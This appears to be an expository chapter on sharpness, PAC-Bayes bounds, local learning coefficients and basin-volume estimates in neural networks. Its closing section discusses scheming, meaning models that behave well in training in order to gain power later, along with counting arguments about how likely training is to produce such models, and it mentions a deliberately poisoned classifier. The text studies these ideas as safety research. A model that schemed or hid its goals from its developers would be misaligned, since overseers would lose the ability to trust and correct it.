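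Scale-adjusted sharpness also falls when a classifier becomes more confident, even if its predictions stay the same. With the loss $\log(1+e^{-w})$ for one correctly classified example, raising $w$ from 5 to 10 lowers the adjusted curvature from 0.17 to 0.005 without changing the classification. An overconfident model can therefore look flat. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested a version that removes this effect by first rescaling the output scores to a standard spread.

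In a model that has not converged, sharpness may measure the length of the gradient rather than curvature. For a small radius, the worst step follows the gradient, so the loss rises in proportion to the gradient's length. Averaging over random steps avoids this, because the gradient terms from steps in opposite directions cancel.

### Bounds that use noisy weights

*PAC-Bayes* theory gives guarantees for networks with random noise in their weights. Let $\theta_0$ be a point chosen before seeing the data, such as the initial weights, and add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation $\sigma$, also chosen in advance, to the trained weights. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

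$$\text{test error}\le\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\|\theta^*-\theta_0\|^2/(2\sigma^2)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\alpha)}{2N}},$$

where both errors are averages over the noise. More noise shrinks the last term but usually raises the training error. A flat solution tolerates more noise and so can have a better bound. With 50,000 examples and weights that moved a distance of 10, the last term is 2.2 for $\sigma=0.01$, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. For $\sigma=0.1$ it is 0.22.

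The bound doesn't require a quadratic model or a stationary point, since it uses the actual error at a finite noise level. It also shows that flatness has to be weighed against the distance the weights moved. Rescaling can make the bound useless, though it remains true. For example, if $\theta_0=0$ in the two-weight network, the squared distance is 2 at $k=1$ and 100 at $k=10$. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) proposes versions that rescaling doesn't affect.

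These guarantees apply to the noisy network and to new examples from the same distribution as the training data. They don't cover new kinds of input, which are often the main concern in safety. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) adds that the guarantees don't explain differences between pretrained language models, because those differences don't come from a gap between training loss and loss on new text.

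### Correlations across trained models

Sharpness predicted generalization only modestly in the largest study of the question, in which Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared over 40 measures. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in that study, two measures combining sharpness with weight size had rank correlations of 0.360 and 0.398 with the generalization gap. Leaving out weight size made little difference.

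Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested scale-adjusted sharpness on more modern networks. In the table, a positive correlation means that sharper models make more errors:

| Networks | Main differences between them | Correlation, familiar test data | Correlation, shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision Transformers, ImageNet | Data augmentation, weight decay, dropout | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
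| 72 CLIP image models, most fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, augmentation | No useful relation | Consistently negative |
| 50 BERT models, sentence inference | Random seed | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation, sharpness-aware training | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the version | Unclear |
| Vision Transformers, CIFAR-10 | Same as for ResNet-18 | −0.68 in one version | Unclear |

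The BERT models' error rates on one set of shifted questions ranged from 45 to 95 percent, but sharpness did not help distinguish the better models from the worse ones.

Sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate, and high learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions. A high learning rate often helps ResNets trained from scratch generalize, and sharpness correlated strongly with test error among ResNets with the same augmentation settings. In fine-tuning, a high learning rate damages the robust features that CLIP learned from a much larger dataset, so the flattest fine-tuned models were often the worst on sketches and other unusual images.

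A simple network shows why no single definition of sharpness can work everywhere. Each input $i$ has two weights, whose product is its coefficient $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that with a suitable adjustment for scale, average sharpness equals the sum of the $|\beta_i|$, while worst-case sharpness equals the largest $|\beta_i|$. For the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$, the sum and the largest value are both 1. For $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$, the sum is 2 and the largest value is 0.5. The first solution is therefore flatter by average sharpness, and the second is flatter by worst-case sharpness. The sum is the better guide to generalization if only a few inputs matter, and the largest value is better if all of them do.

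In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) found stronger correlations for image classifiers in some settings. They trained a CIFAR-10 network 64 times with each of several optimisers. With a constant learning rate, scale-adjusted sharpness correlated with the generalization gap at 0.45 to 0.69 within each optimiser. The relation didn't hold across optimisers, and it disappeared with a decreasing learning rate, which is the normal choice and gave better accuracy.

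Cheng and colleagues measured sharpness and complexity separately. They compared pairs of models in which one was lower on both, and counted how often that model had the larger generalization gap. For a ResNet-18 without normalisation layers, with the size of the weights as the measure of complexity, this happened in 49.5 percent of pairs when they used Hessian sharpness, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When they instead measured the rise in loss under noise half as large as each weight, it happened in 3.4 percent. Sharpness therefore failed in this network largely because it was measured too close to the minimum, where the quadratic model applies.

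The low percentage excludes pairs in which the two measures disagree. Much of the success also comes from the complexity measure. When this was the size of the network's output scores instead of its weights, even Hessian sharpness was wrong for only 4.1 percent of the pairs. Large scores increase the loss on wrong answers, which by itself widens a gap measured in cross-entropy. Most combinations failed on another network, a WideResNet without normalisation, where even the better ones were wrong for around 30 percent of pairs.

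Researchers keep proposing new definitions of sharpness, and the correlations they report with generalization need careful reading. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation on several tasks, but its definition has an adjustable parameter, and the plots use the value that gives the highest correlation. Someone judging a new model can't choose the parameter that way.

### Evidence from language models

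The most direct test on language models is in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026). They measured flatness by the trace of the Fisher matrix, which for cross-entropy loss is the sum of the Gauss-Newton eigenvalues. Across nine base models, those with lower curvature per parameter tended to give better answers on four business tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Nearly all of this correlation reflected model size, because larger models had lower curvature and gave better answers. Adjusting for size reduced the correlation to about −0.15.

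They then fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models in 224 runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. Within each combination of model and fine-tuning method, loss on held-out data ranked the runs by answer quality fairly well, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. The Fisher trace predicted quality less well in every group, and in one group its correlation had the wrong sign. Among pairs of runs with almost equal loss, the flatter run scored higher 57 to 77 percent of the time, so flatness may provide a little information about quality beyond what loss provides.

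Flatness was more closely related to the general abilities a model kept after fine-tuning. Among eight checkpoints trained with two optimisers, the trace correlated at −0.71 with scores on IFEval, an instruction-following test. Eight checkpoints are too few to rule out chance. Across runs of different lengths, the corresponding correlation at equal loss was −0.19, and sharper models did better on the task they had been fine-tuned for.

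### Why sharpness-aware training can still help

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) trains a network to have low loss at nearby weights as well as at its own. At each step, it moves a distance $\rho$ up the gradient $g$, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L\!\left(\theta+\rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}\right).$$

This needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation. Cheng and colleagues point out that a quantity can be useful to penalise in training even if it is a poor way to compare finished models. Weight decay is a familiar example.

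The row of two-weight networks shows how this can happen. With suitably scaled inputs, the trace of the Hessian at a minimum is

$$\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)=2\sum_i|\beta_i|+\sum_i\big(|u_i|-|v_i|\big)^2.$$

The last sum measures how unbalanced the weights are and has no effect on the output. Suppose model A has coefficients $(1,0)$, built from the weights 3 and 1/3, and model B has coefficients $(1,1)$ with all weights equal to 1. Model A is simpler, but its trace is 9.1, compared with 4 for B. Training that reduces the trace can bring A's down to 2 by balancing its weights. Reducing it further requires shrinking the coefficients, which favours solutions that use few inputs. Penalising the trace therefore helps if few inputs matter, even though comparing the original traces ranks the two models wrongly.

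An improvement from such training doesn't prove that flatness caused it. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that other regularisers can improve generalization while making the solution sharper. In one experiment that deliberately changed flatness, networks pushed away from flat solutions took much longer to generalize after memorising their training data. But Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that the flatness measure in that experiment can grow without limit while the predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class is enough to do this. A training step on the measure can then affect two classifiers differently even though they make the same predictions.

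### Robustness to fine-tuning

The quadratic model gives a clear reason to expect flatness to help with fine-tuning, because if the gradient is negligible, lower curvature along the fine-tuning step means a smaller rise in the pretraining loss. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* by pretraining small language models with and without SAM and then fine-tuning them on five datasets. For a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, the pretraining loss rose by about 0.1 with SAM and 0.5 without it, at the same fine-tuning loss. A higher learning rate and a shorter final phase of learning rate decay also helped, but sometimes made the base model worse.

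They then used SAM for the last 50 billion tokens of training OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This reduced the loss of general ability by 22 to 35 percent after fine-tuning on two mathematics datasets and one instruction dataset, but it didn't help after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

Watts and colleagues also compared the quadratic prediction with the actual loss after fine-tuning. The prediction was usually too high, especially after long pretraining or with a high fine-tuning learning rate. It was more accurate for models trained with SAM. Those models also had lower curvature along the fine-tuning direction, which supports the proposed mechanism. To check a model for this kind of fragility, it therefore makes more sense to measure curvature along a realistic fine-tuning step than to compute the largest eigenvalue. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for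 Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar measurement in fewer than ten forward passes once the step is known.

These tests measured losses and benchmark scores, so they don't show that a flatter model keeps refusing harmful requests. Developers usually train refusals after pretraining, and low curvature in the pretraining loss doesn't protect what the model learned later. As with pruning, a change in rare behaviour may also barely affect the average loss.

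### Robustness to quantization

Researchers have also measured the effects of quantization directly. With weights stored in 4 bits, the SAM version of OLMo-2-1B lost 40 percent less benchmark performance than the standard version. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 24 billion tokens, quantization raised the loss by 0.08 with SAM, compared with 0.14 without it.

Armstrong (2026), in *When Flat Minima Fail*, seems to disagree. He quantized 154 checkpoints of the language model Pythia-160m. After the unquantized model's loss levelled off, the damage from 4-bit storage grew enormously, while the increase in perplexity from 8-bit storage stayed below 1 percent. He concludes that flatness doesn't protect against 4-bit rounding, but he reports no curvature measurements.

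His figures actually fit a quadratic with increasing curvature fairly well. A 4-bit grid is about 17 times as coarse as an 8-bit one, so the quadratic model predicts up to about 290 times as much damage, and somewhat less here because his 4-bit format adapts to smaller groups of weights. Converting his perplexities to losses gives:

| Training step | Rise in loss, 8 bits | Rise in loss, 4 bits | Ratio |
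|---|---|---|---|
| 77,000 | 0.0011 | 0.12 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 0.0020 | 0.39 | 190 |
| 120,000 | 0.0056 | 0.95 | 170 |
| 143,000 | 0.0079 | 1.82 | 230 |

The 8-bit damage also grew about sevenfold, but it started so low that it remained harmless. The experiment is good evidence that a level loss curve doesn't mean a model is ready for quantization, but it is weak evidence against flatness.

### Robustness to shifted and altered inputs

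The evidence on distribution shift is mixed. The flatter CLIP models did worse on shifted images, but in *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), flatter detectors of fake speech made fewer errors on five of six unfamiliar datasets. The loss landscape of the training data gives no direct information about different kinds of input, so the result probably depends on what made the models flat, and a developer has to test on shifted data.

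A stronger claim is that flatness can certify that small changes to an input won't raise the loss much. Opazo found an error in one such certificate. It drops the gradient term because training has reached a minimum, but there the gradients of the individual examples only average to zero, and each can still be large. Suppose the training data contain the same input three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The best model gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, and the loss on each example still has a slope. Changing the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on a label-1 example by 0.0023, more than 210 times what the certificate allows.

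The same error matters in trained networks. Opazo altered the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 classifiers by up to 0.3 percent of their length, in the direction of the gradient. The loss rose by more than the curvature term for every one of 2,048 test images in every network. His corrected bound keeps the gradient:

$$\ell(h+d)-\ell(h)\le\|g_h\|\,\|d\|+\tfrac18D^2\|d\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $h$ its features, $d$ the change in them, $g_h$ the gradient with respect to them, and $D$ the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. This bound holds for any $d$ and doesn't require a converged model. To turn it into a guarantee about the input itself, one also needs a limit on how much the earlier layers can magnify a change.

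## Estimating basin volume and arguing about which solutions training finds

Sharpness usually reflects a few steep directions, or an average over many. Basin volume combines all directions into one number, and some researchers use it to predict what training will produce. If training picked at random among the weight settings that fit the data, a behaviour that fills a thousand times as much weight space would appear a thousand times as often. Comparing volumes could then show whether training is more likely to produce an honest model or one that behaves well only while people are watching.

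This argument needs a way to measure volume and evidence that training selects solutions in proportion to it.

### When the determinant is zero

In the quadratic model, a basin is an ellipsoid with volume proportional to $T^{n/2}/\sqrt{\det H}$, where $T$ is the loss tolerance. A single zero eigenvalue makes that volume infinite. Damping with a constant $\mu$ makes it finite, but each flat direction then multiplies the volume by $1/\sqrt\mu$. With 1,000 flat directions, reducing $\mu$ tenfold makes the volume $10^{500}$ times as large.

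Changing the constant can even change which of two solutions looks bigger. Suppose solution A has eigenvalues 100 and 0, and solution B has 1 and 0.1. With damping of 0.01, B's ellipse is three times as large as A's, but with damping of 0.0001, A's is about three times as large as B's.

The formula also gets the effect of the tolerance wrong. In the two-weight network, the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ is at most $T$ when $ab$ is within $\sqrt{2T}$ of 1. Between $a=0.5$ and $a=2$, these points form a strip around the curve $ab=1$, with area

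$$\int_{0.5}^{2}\frac{2\sqrt{2T}}{a}\,da = 2\sqrt{2T}\,\ln 4\approx 3.9\,\sqrt T.$$

| Tolerance $T$ | Actual area | Ellipse, damping 0.01 | Ellipse, damping 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 4.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.039 | 0.0044 | 0.044 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0039 | 0.000044 | 0.00044 |

When the tolerance falls by a factor of 100, the strip gets ten times narrower but stays the same length, so its area falls by a factor of 10. The ellipse gets ten times narrower and ten times shorter, so its area falls by a factor of 100. A damping constant can match the true area at one tolerance, but not at every tolerance.

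### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) describes how fast the true volume shrinks. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it as the exponent $\kappa$ in

$$V(T)\approx C\,T^{\kappa}\,(-\log T)^{m-1}\quad\text{as } T\to0,$$

where $C$ is a constant and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. If every eigenvalue at an isolated minimum is positive, then $\kappa=n/2$ and $m=1$, as in the quadratic model. Degenerate minima have smaller exponents. For the two-weight network, $\kappa$ is ½, while a full-rank quadratic in two dimensions has $\kappa=1$. For the network that uses a single weight twice, with loss $w^4/2$, it is ¼ instead of ½.

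The multiplicity matters where valleys cross. If the two-weight network has target 0 instead of 1, every point with $a=0$ or $b=0$ is a solution. Near the crossing at $a=b=0$, the volume is roughly proportional to $\sqrt T\,\log(1/T)$, so $\kappa=½$ and $m=2$.

The coefficient also measures complexity, since specifying the weights precisely enough takes about $\kappa$ more bits each time the tolerance halves. Unlike sharpness, it doesn't change under smooth, reversible changes of variables. In the two-weight network it is ½ at every point $(k,1/k)$, so Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection doesn't apply.

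The LLC comes from *singular learning theory*, the statistical theory of models in which different weights can produce the same function. The theory's main result concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits $N$ training examples. For the region around a minimum $\theta^*$, the negative logarithm of the total probability is, apart from a constant shared by all regions, approximately

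$$N L(\theta^*)+\kappa\log N.$$

A lower coefficient can therefore offset a slightly higher loss. With 10,000 examples, a coefficient lower by 100 offsets an average loss higher by 0.092. With a million examples, it offsets only 0.0014, so the loss matters more as the data accumulate.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Exact values of the LLC are known for only a few kinds of model. Lau and colleagues estimate it with SGLD, the sampler that Kreer and colleagues use for Bayesian influence functions. The estimate depends on how much higher the loss is, on average, at the sampled points than at the trained weights:

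$$\hat\kappa=N\beta\,\big(\mathbb E[L(\theta)]-L(\theta^*)\big),\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log N}.$$

The average loss indicates the exponent because steeper growth keeps the samples closer to the minimum. A direction along which the loss grows as $|x|^p$ adds exactly $1/p$ to the estimate, whatever the curvature. A quadratic direction adds ½, a quartic one ¼, and an exactly flat one nothing.

The sampler's pull towards the trained weights, of strength $\gamma$, also affects the result. In the quadratic model, it changes the estimate to

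$$\hat\kappa=\frac12\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\gamma/(N\beta)},$$

which is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above $\gamma/(N\beta)$. Apart from the factor of ½, this is the same kind of sum that sets the prior precision in the Laplace approximation. In a model with no gap between small and large eigenvalues, such as Meterez and colleagues' language model, the estimate therefore depends heavily on $\gamma$. Two models are comparable only if the sampler used the same settings for both.

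The definition also assumes that the trained weights are at a local minimum. If training stopped early, the sampler may find weights with lower loss, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. With a million examples, $N\beta$ is about 72,000, so finding weights with a loss lower by 0.01 reduces the estimate by about 720.

Sampling can also fail at a true minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence proofs for SGLD don't apply to networks with several layers, because the gradient grows too fast far from the minimum. For example, in the two-weight network, a gradient step with step size 0.01 moves $a$ and $b$ from 20 to about −60, and the next step moves them to about 2,080. On a parabola with curvature below 200, the same step size would bring the weights closer to the minimum from any distance.

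Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which have no activation functions and whose exact coefficients are known. At the step sizes where plain SGLD gave the right answer on average, a significant fraction of runs diverged. Samplers that adjust the step for each weight, as the optimisers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

On a small language model, for which the true coefficient is unknown, the RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent estimates and failed obviously when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong number without warning. Users should therefore try several step sizes and reject any estimate above $n/2$, the theoretical maximum.

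### What the coefficient has tracked

Lau and colleagues accurately estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. This is encouraging, but sharpness also tracked the learning rate, and it misled researchers when a high learning rate damaged the model. The experiment doesn't show whether the LLC avoids that problem.

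In Transformers, the LLC has mainly helped researchers divide training into stages. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked the estimated coefficient in two learning settings. Most of the stages it identified coincided with changes in the models' internal structure and behaviour. Developers would like to use changes in the coefficient to predict when a new ability is about to appear. But Barez and colleagues note that researchers have mostly matched these changes to known events after training, and that no one has yet predicted a transition in advance.

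Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked the estimates another way in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They compressed many training checkpoints of Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how much compression each could take before its loss rose by a set amount. Checkpoints with larger estimated coefficients were harder to compress, and for quantization the relationship was linear over much of training. This supports using the estimates to compare checkpoints, but it can't confirm their absolute size, because the true coefficient of a large Transformer is unknown.

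### Measuring volume with random rays

Two basins with the same coefficient can still differ greatly in size because the constant $C$ differs. Scherlis and Belrose therefore estimate the volume itself, using a method that needs no Hessian. They move from the trained weights in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by more than a set amount, usually a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01. If $r$ is the distance travelled, the volume is proportional to the average of $r^n$ over all directions.

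Some weights can change by any amount without affecting the predictions. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them have no effect. The basin extends forever in these directions, which would make its volume infinite. Scherlis and Belrose keep the volume finite by weighting each point by its probability under the distribution that sets the initial weights. The weighted volume is the probability that a randomly initialised network would already behave like the trained one.

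For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated probability is one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. That is about 39 bits of information per weight, more than the 32 bits normally used to store a number. Part of the excess could come from trained weights being much larger than initial ones, but the estimated probability is probably also too low.

Simple random sampling gives volume estimates that are far too low. Take an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 in half of them and 0.01 in the rest. Its volume is $10^{-1000}$ times that of a unit ball. A typical random ray has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit its length to about 0.014, which gives an estimated ratio of $0.014^{1000}$, or about $10^{-1850}$. The typical ray therefore underestimates the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude. The formula is correct on average only because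 of extremely rare rays that point almost exactly along the long axes, and no feasible sample will include one.

The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of $10^m$ is at most $10^{-m}$, so the result is in practice a lower bound, and larger estimates are better. Scherlis and Belrose raise the estimate by choosing more rays in directions where they expect the region to extend far, then correcting for that choice. If the region were a perfect ellipsoid, stretching the rays by $H^{-1/2}$ would give the exact volume from a single ray.

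They tested whether networks that generalize badly occupy less volume. They trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, one normally and one "poisoned" with an extra loss term that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of images. Both had low training loss. The poisoned network had the smaller estimated volume, with or without the correction for long directions. The difference appeared even when they estimated volume using clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

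The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. The comparison also uses lower bounds on the volumes. If the poisoned network's region were more elongated, the method would underestimate its volume by more, which could produce a difference even if the true volumes were equal.

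### Two puzzling results

The quadratic model predicts that the full Hessian is the best guide to the long directions. Scherlis and Belrose tested this on a digit classifier with 4,810 weights. They used the Hessian of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the Gauss-Newton matrix for this classifier. The full matrix gave almost the same estimate as uncorrected sampling. Its diagonal alone, or the running averages of squared gradients that Adam keeps, gave much larger and therefore better estimates.

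This surprised Scherlis and Belrose. They suggest that the directions with the least curvature may be slightly misaligned with the longest directions, but they can't explain why restricting the correction to individual weights helps so much. Curved valleys may be part of the explanation. In the two-weight network, with a tolerance of 0.0001, one can move about 17 times as far in a straight line along the flat direction as along the steep one, whereas the Hessian with damping of 0.0001 predicts 141 times as far. Scherlis and Belrose chose the damping constant that gave the largest estimate, but one constant can't correct every flat direction in a larger network.

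The other result seems to support the quadratic model. With an allowed change in behaviour of $T$, the estimated volume of Pythia 31M scaled as $T^{n/2}$, as it would for a full-rank quadratic. The image classifiers' volumes scaled the same way for tolerances between 0.00001 and 0.01. Studies of the LLC, by contrast, find exponents below $n/2$.

Scherlis and Belrose give two possible reasons. Their measure compares all of a model's predictions with the original ones, which may leave fewer flat directions than the training loss does. Weighting by the initial distribution also cuts off completely flat directions. Neither reason seems sufficient. In the two-weight network at $a=b=1$, the change in behaviour equals the loss, so both have an exponent of ½. If the weighting cuts off a flat direction at a fixed length, that length doesn't shrink with the tolerance, so the direction adds nothing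 to the exponent.

The exponent may instead come from measuring along rays. Suppose that half of a network's $n$ directions are flat out to a fixed cutoff and the rest are curved. The true volume then scales as $T^{n/4}$. But almost every random ray has some component along the curved directions, so its length is proportional to $\sqrt T$ and the estimated volume scales as $T^{n/2}$. The measured exponent is therefore good evidence that behaviour changes quadratically along typical straight lines, but weak evidence that the whole region is an ellipsoid.

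### Does training select by volume?

Even a perfect measure of volume would predict training only if training selected solutions in proportion to it. Scherlis and Belrose separate the two questions. For two sets of solutions A and B with low training loss,

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}=\log\frac{\text{volume of }A}{\text{volume of }B}+\log\frac{\text{density in }A}{\text{density in }B},$$

where the density measures how strongly training concentrates probability on the average point of each set. The *volume hypothesis*, in its strictest form, requires the last term to be zero whenever the losses are equal. Scherlis and Belrose think that this is probably false for real networks. They find it more plausible that training is fair between basins but not within each one.

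An example with a single weight shows how the density can matter. Suppose the loss has two equally good minima, at −0.5 and 0.5, with a ridge at 0, and that the curvature is 100 at the first and 1 at the second. The quadratic model estimates that the second basin is ten times as wide as the first. But if the weight starts at a random point between −1 and 1, gradient descent with small steps reaches each minimum half of the time, because the side of the ridge where the weight starts determines which minimum it reaches.

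Noise could make training depend on basin volume by letting the weights cross ridges between basins. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like a Bayesian sampler if its gradient noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, but in practice the noise is stronger in steep directions.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* They trained between 10,000 and a million networks on each of several two-class tasks and counted how often each pattern of answers on the test set appeared. They also estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce the same pattern. The two frequencies agreed well, although the probabilities of different patterns varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. However, the estimate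 for random weights used an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Changing the optimiser or batch size also led to small but measurable differences.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues) tested the idea more directly by drawing random weights until a network happened to fit the training data. With very few training examples, these networks did about as well on new data as networks trained with SGD. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) traced this result to a poor choice of initial weights, which made SGD stop improving too early. When Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment with 16 images of two digits, SGD and random drawing both reached about 83 percent accuracy with those initial weights. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while random drawing did not improve.

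Drawing weights at random is feasible only for tiny datasets. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, went further with a method from statistical physics. Their sampler keeps a running estimate of how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, and it moves away from combinations it has visited often. This lets it reach very rare settings. They used networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, and compared the typical perfect fit with full-batch gradient descent. For the smallest architecture, the test accuracies were:

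| Training images | Digits, typical solution | Digits, gradient descent | FashionMNIST, typical solution | FashionMNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with studies of larger datasets, in which typical solutions did as well as trained ones. But the advantage shrinks partly because both accuracies approach 100 percent. With 30 images of digits, the typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On FashionMNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The trend is therefore less clear in the error ratios than in the accuracy gaps. The networks are also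 far smaller and simpler than modern ones.

Architecture also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo et al., 2025) studied networks that learn a matrix as a product of other matrices. It proved that as these networks get wider, random solutions that fit the training data become no better than chance on new data. As the networks get deeper, random solutions become perfect on new data, at least when the networks have no activation functions and the weights are suitably scaled. Gradient descent generalised well in both cases. *Neural Redshift* (Teney and Hartmann, 2024) found that random networks favour simple functions only if they have certain components, such as ReLU units or layer normalisation. Other designs favour complex functions.

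Optimisers can also select unusual solutions that look normal in tests. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compared networks sampled by volume with networks trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. Both generalised perfectly. After they had also memorised some noisy data, the sampled networks kept about 95 percent accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones kept only about 75 percent. So even if volume predicts test accuracy, it may not predict other properties that matter for safety.

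### Broad basins and their critics

In discussions of AI alignment, the volume argument is often that training favours broad basins, and that broad basins contain simple solutions that generalize well. The first claim depends on how closely training follows volume. The second fails when the basins come from different datasets. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes minima from small datasets as counterexamples to the idea that flat minima generalize. A small dataset rules out fewer weight settings, so its solutions can have a large volume and still do badly on new data. Volume also tends to shrink during training as a model learns more, as it did in Pythia 31M. A broad basin therefore suggests a good solution only when compared with other solutions that fit the same data equally well.

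A more basic objection comes from singular learning theory. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that broad basins alone don't explain generalization. In the quadratic model, basin volumes differ only in the constant that multiplies $T^{n/2}$. In a real network, the exponents differ too, and for a small enough tolerance $T$, the basin with the lower exponent is always larger, whatever the constants.

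But the tolerance $T$ may have to be extremely small. If one basin has volume $1000\,T$ and another has volume $\sqrt T$, the second is larger only when $T$ is below 0.000001. Real models are trained on finite data, and training often stops well short of a minimum, so the constants may matter more than the exponents. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume over a range of tolerances partly for this reason.

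The theory also describes Bayesian learning, not SGD, so it needs the same evidence about training as the simpler volume argument. A low coefficient doesn't by itself guarantee good behaviour on new inputs. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalizes depends on the new data, not only on the training set and the network. Even if most of the volume belongs to solutions that generalize, we still have to explain why the network's simple functions match the problem. A low coefficient is even weaker evidence of good behaviour on inputs unlike the training data, where a model's goals could make the most difference.

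### Counting arguments about scheming

A *scheming* model behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith discusses an argument that training is likely to produce such models. A model that does well because it wants what its developers intended needs a fairly specific goal. There are many more ways to be a schemer, because almost any long-term goal can give a model a reason to behave well in training. Carlsmith puts more trust in a looser version of the argument, in which scheming deserves serious attention unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it.

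Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict neural networks never generalize. For 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, there are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely correct. A large enough network could fit its training data and still give almost any of the others. Trained networks often do well on new questions, so counting possible functions is a poor guide to what training finds.

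This is a strong reply to a count that gives every goal or function equal weight. A defender of the argument can instead count weight settings, which makes the argument a claim about volume. Suppose there are a million schemer goals for every honest one, but specifying a schemer's weights takes 100 more bits. The schemers' total volume is then about $10^{-24}$ times that of the honest solutions. If it took 10 fewer bits instead, their volume would be about a billion times that of the honest solutions.

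Nobody knows these numbers, and small errors in them would determine the answer. For Pythia 31M, changing the estimated exponent by one part in a million changes the volume by 360 orders of magnitude, more than any plausible number of goals could offset.

The success of neural networks on ordinary test data is only weak evidence that training avoids schemers. It suggests that training avoids networks that overfit, since those give wrong answers on such data, but a competent schemer would answer correctly. The poisoned-network experiment has the same limitation, because it penalised good performance on ordinary images.

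Scherlis and Belrose hope that volume estimates will eventually help detect scheming and other hidden behaviour. One could start by training some models to hide a goal and comparing their volumes with those of honest models that perform equally well. But each estimate covers only the region around one network, while the argument about scheming concerns the total volume of all schemers. One would also need to measure how often ordinary training reaches each kind of solution, because the density term could outweigh any difference in volume.
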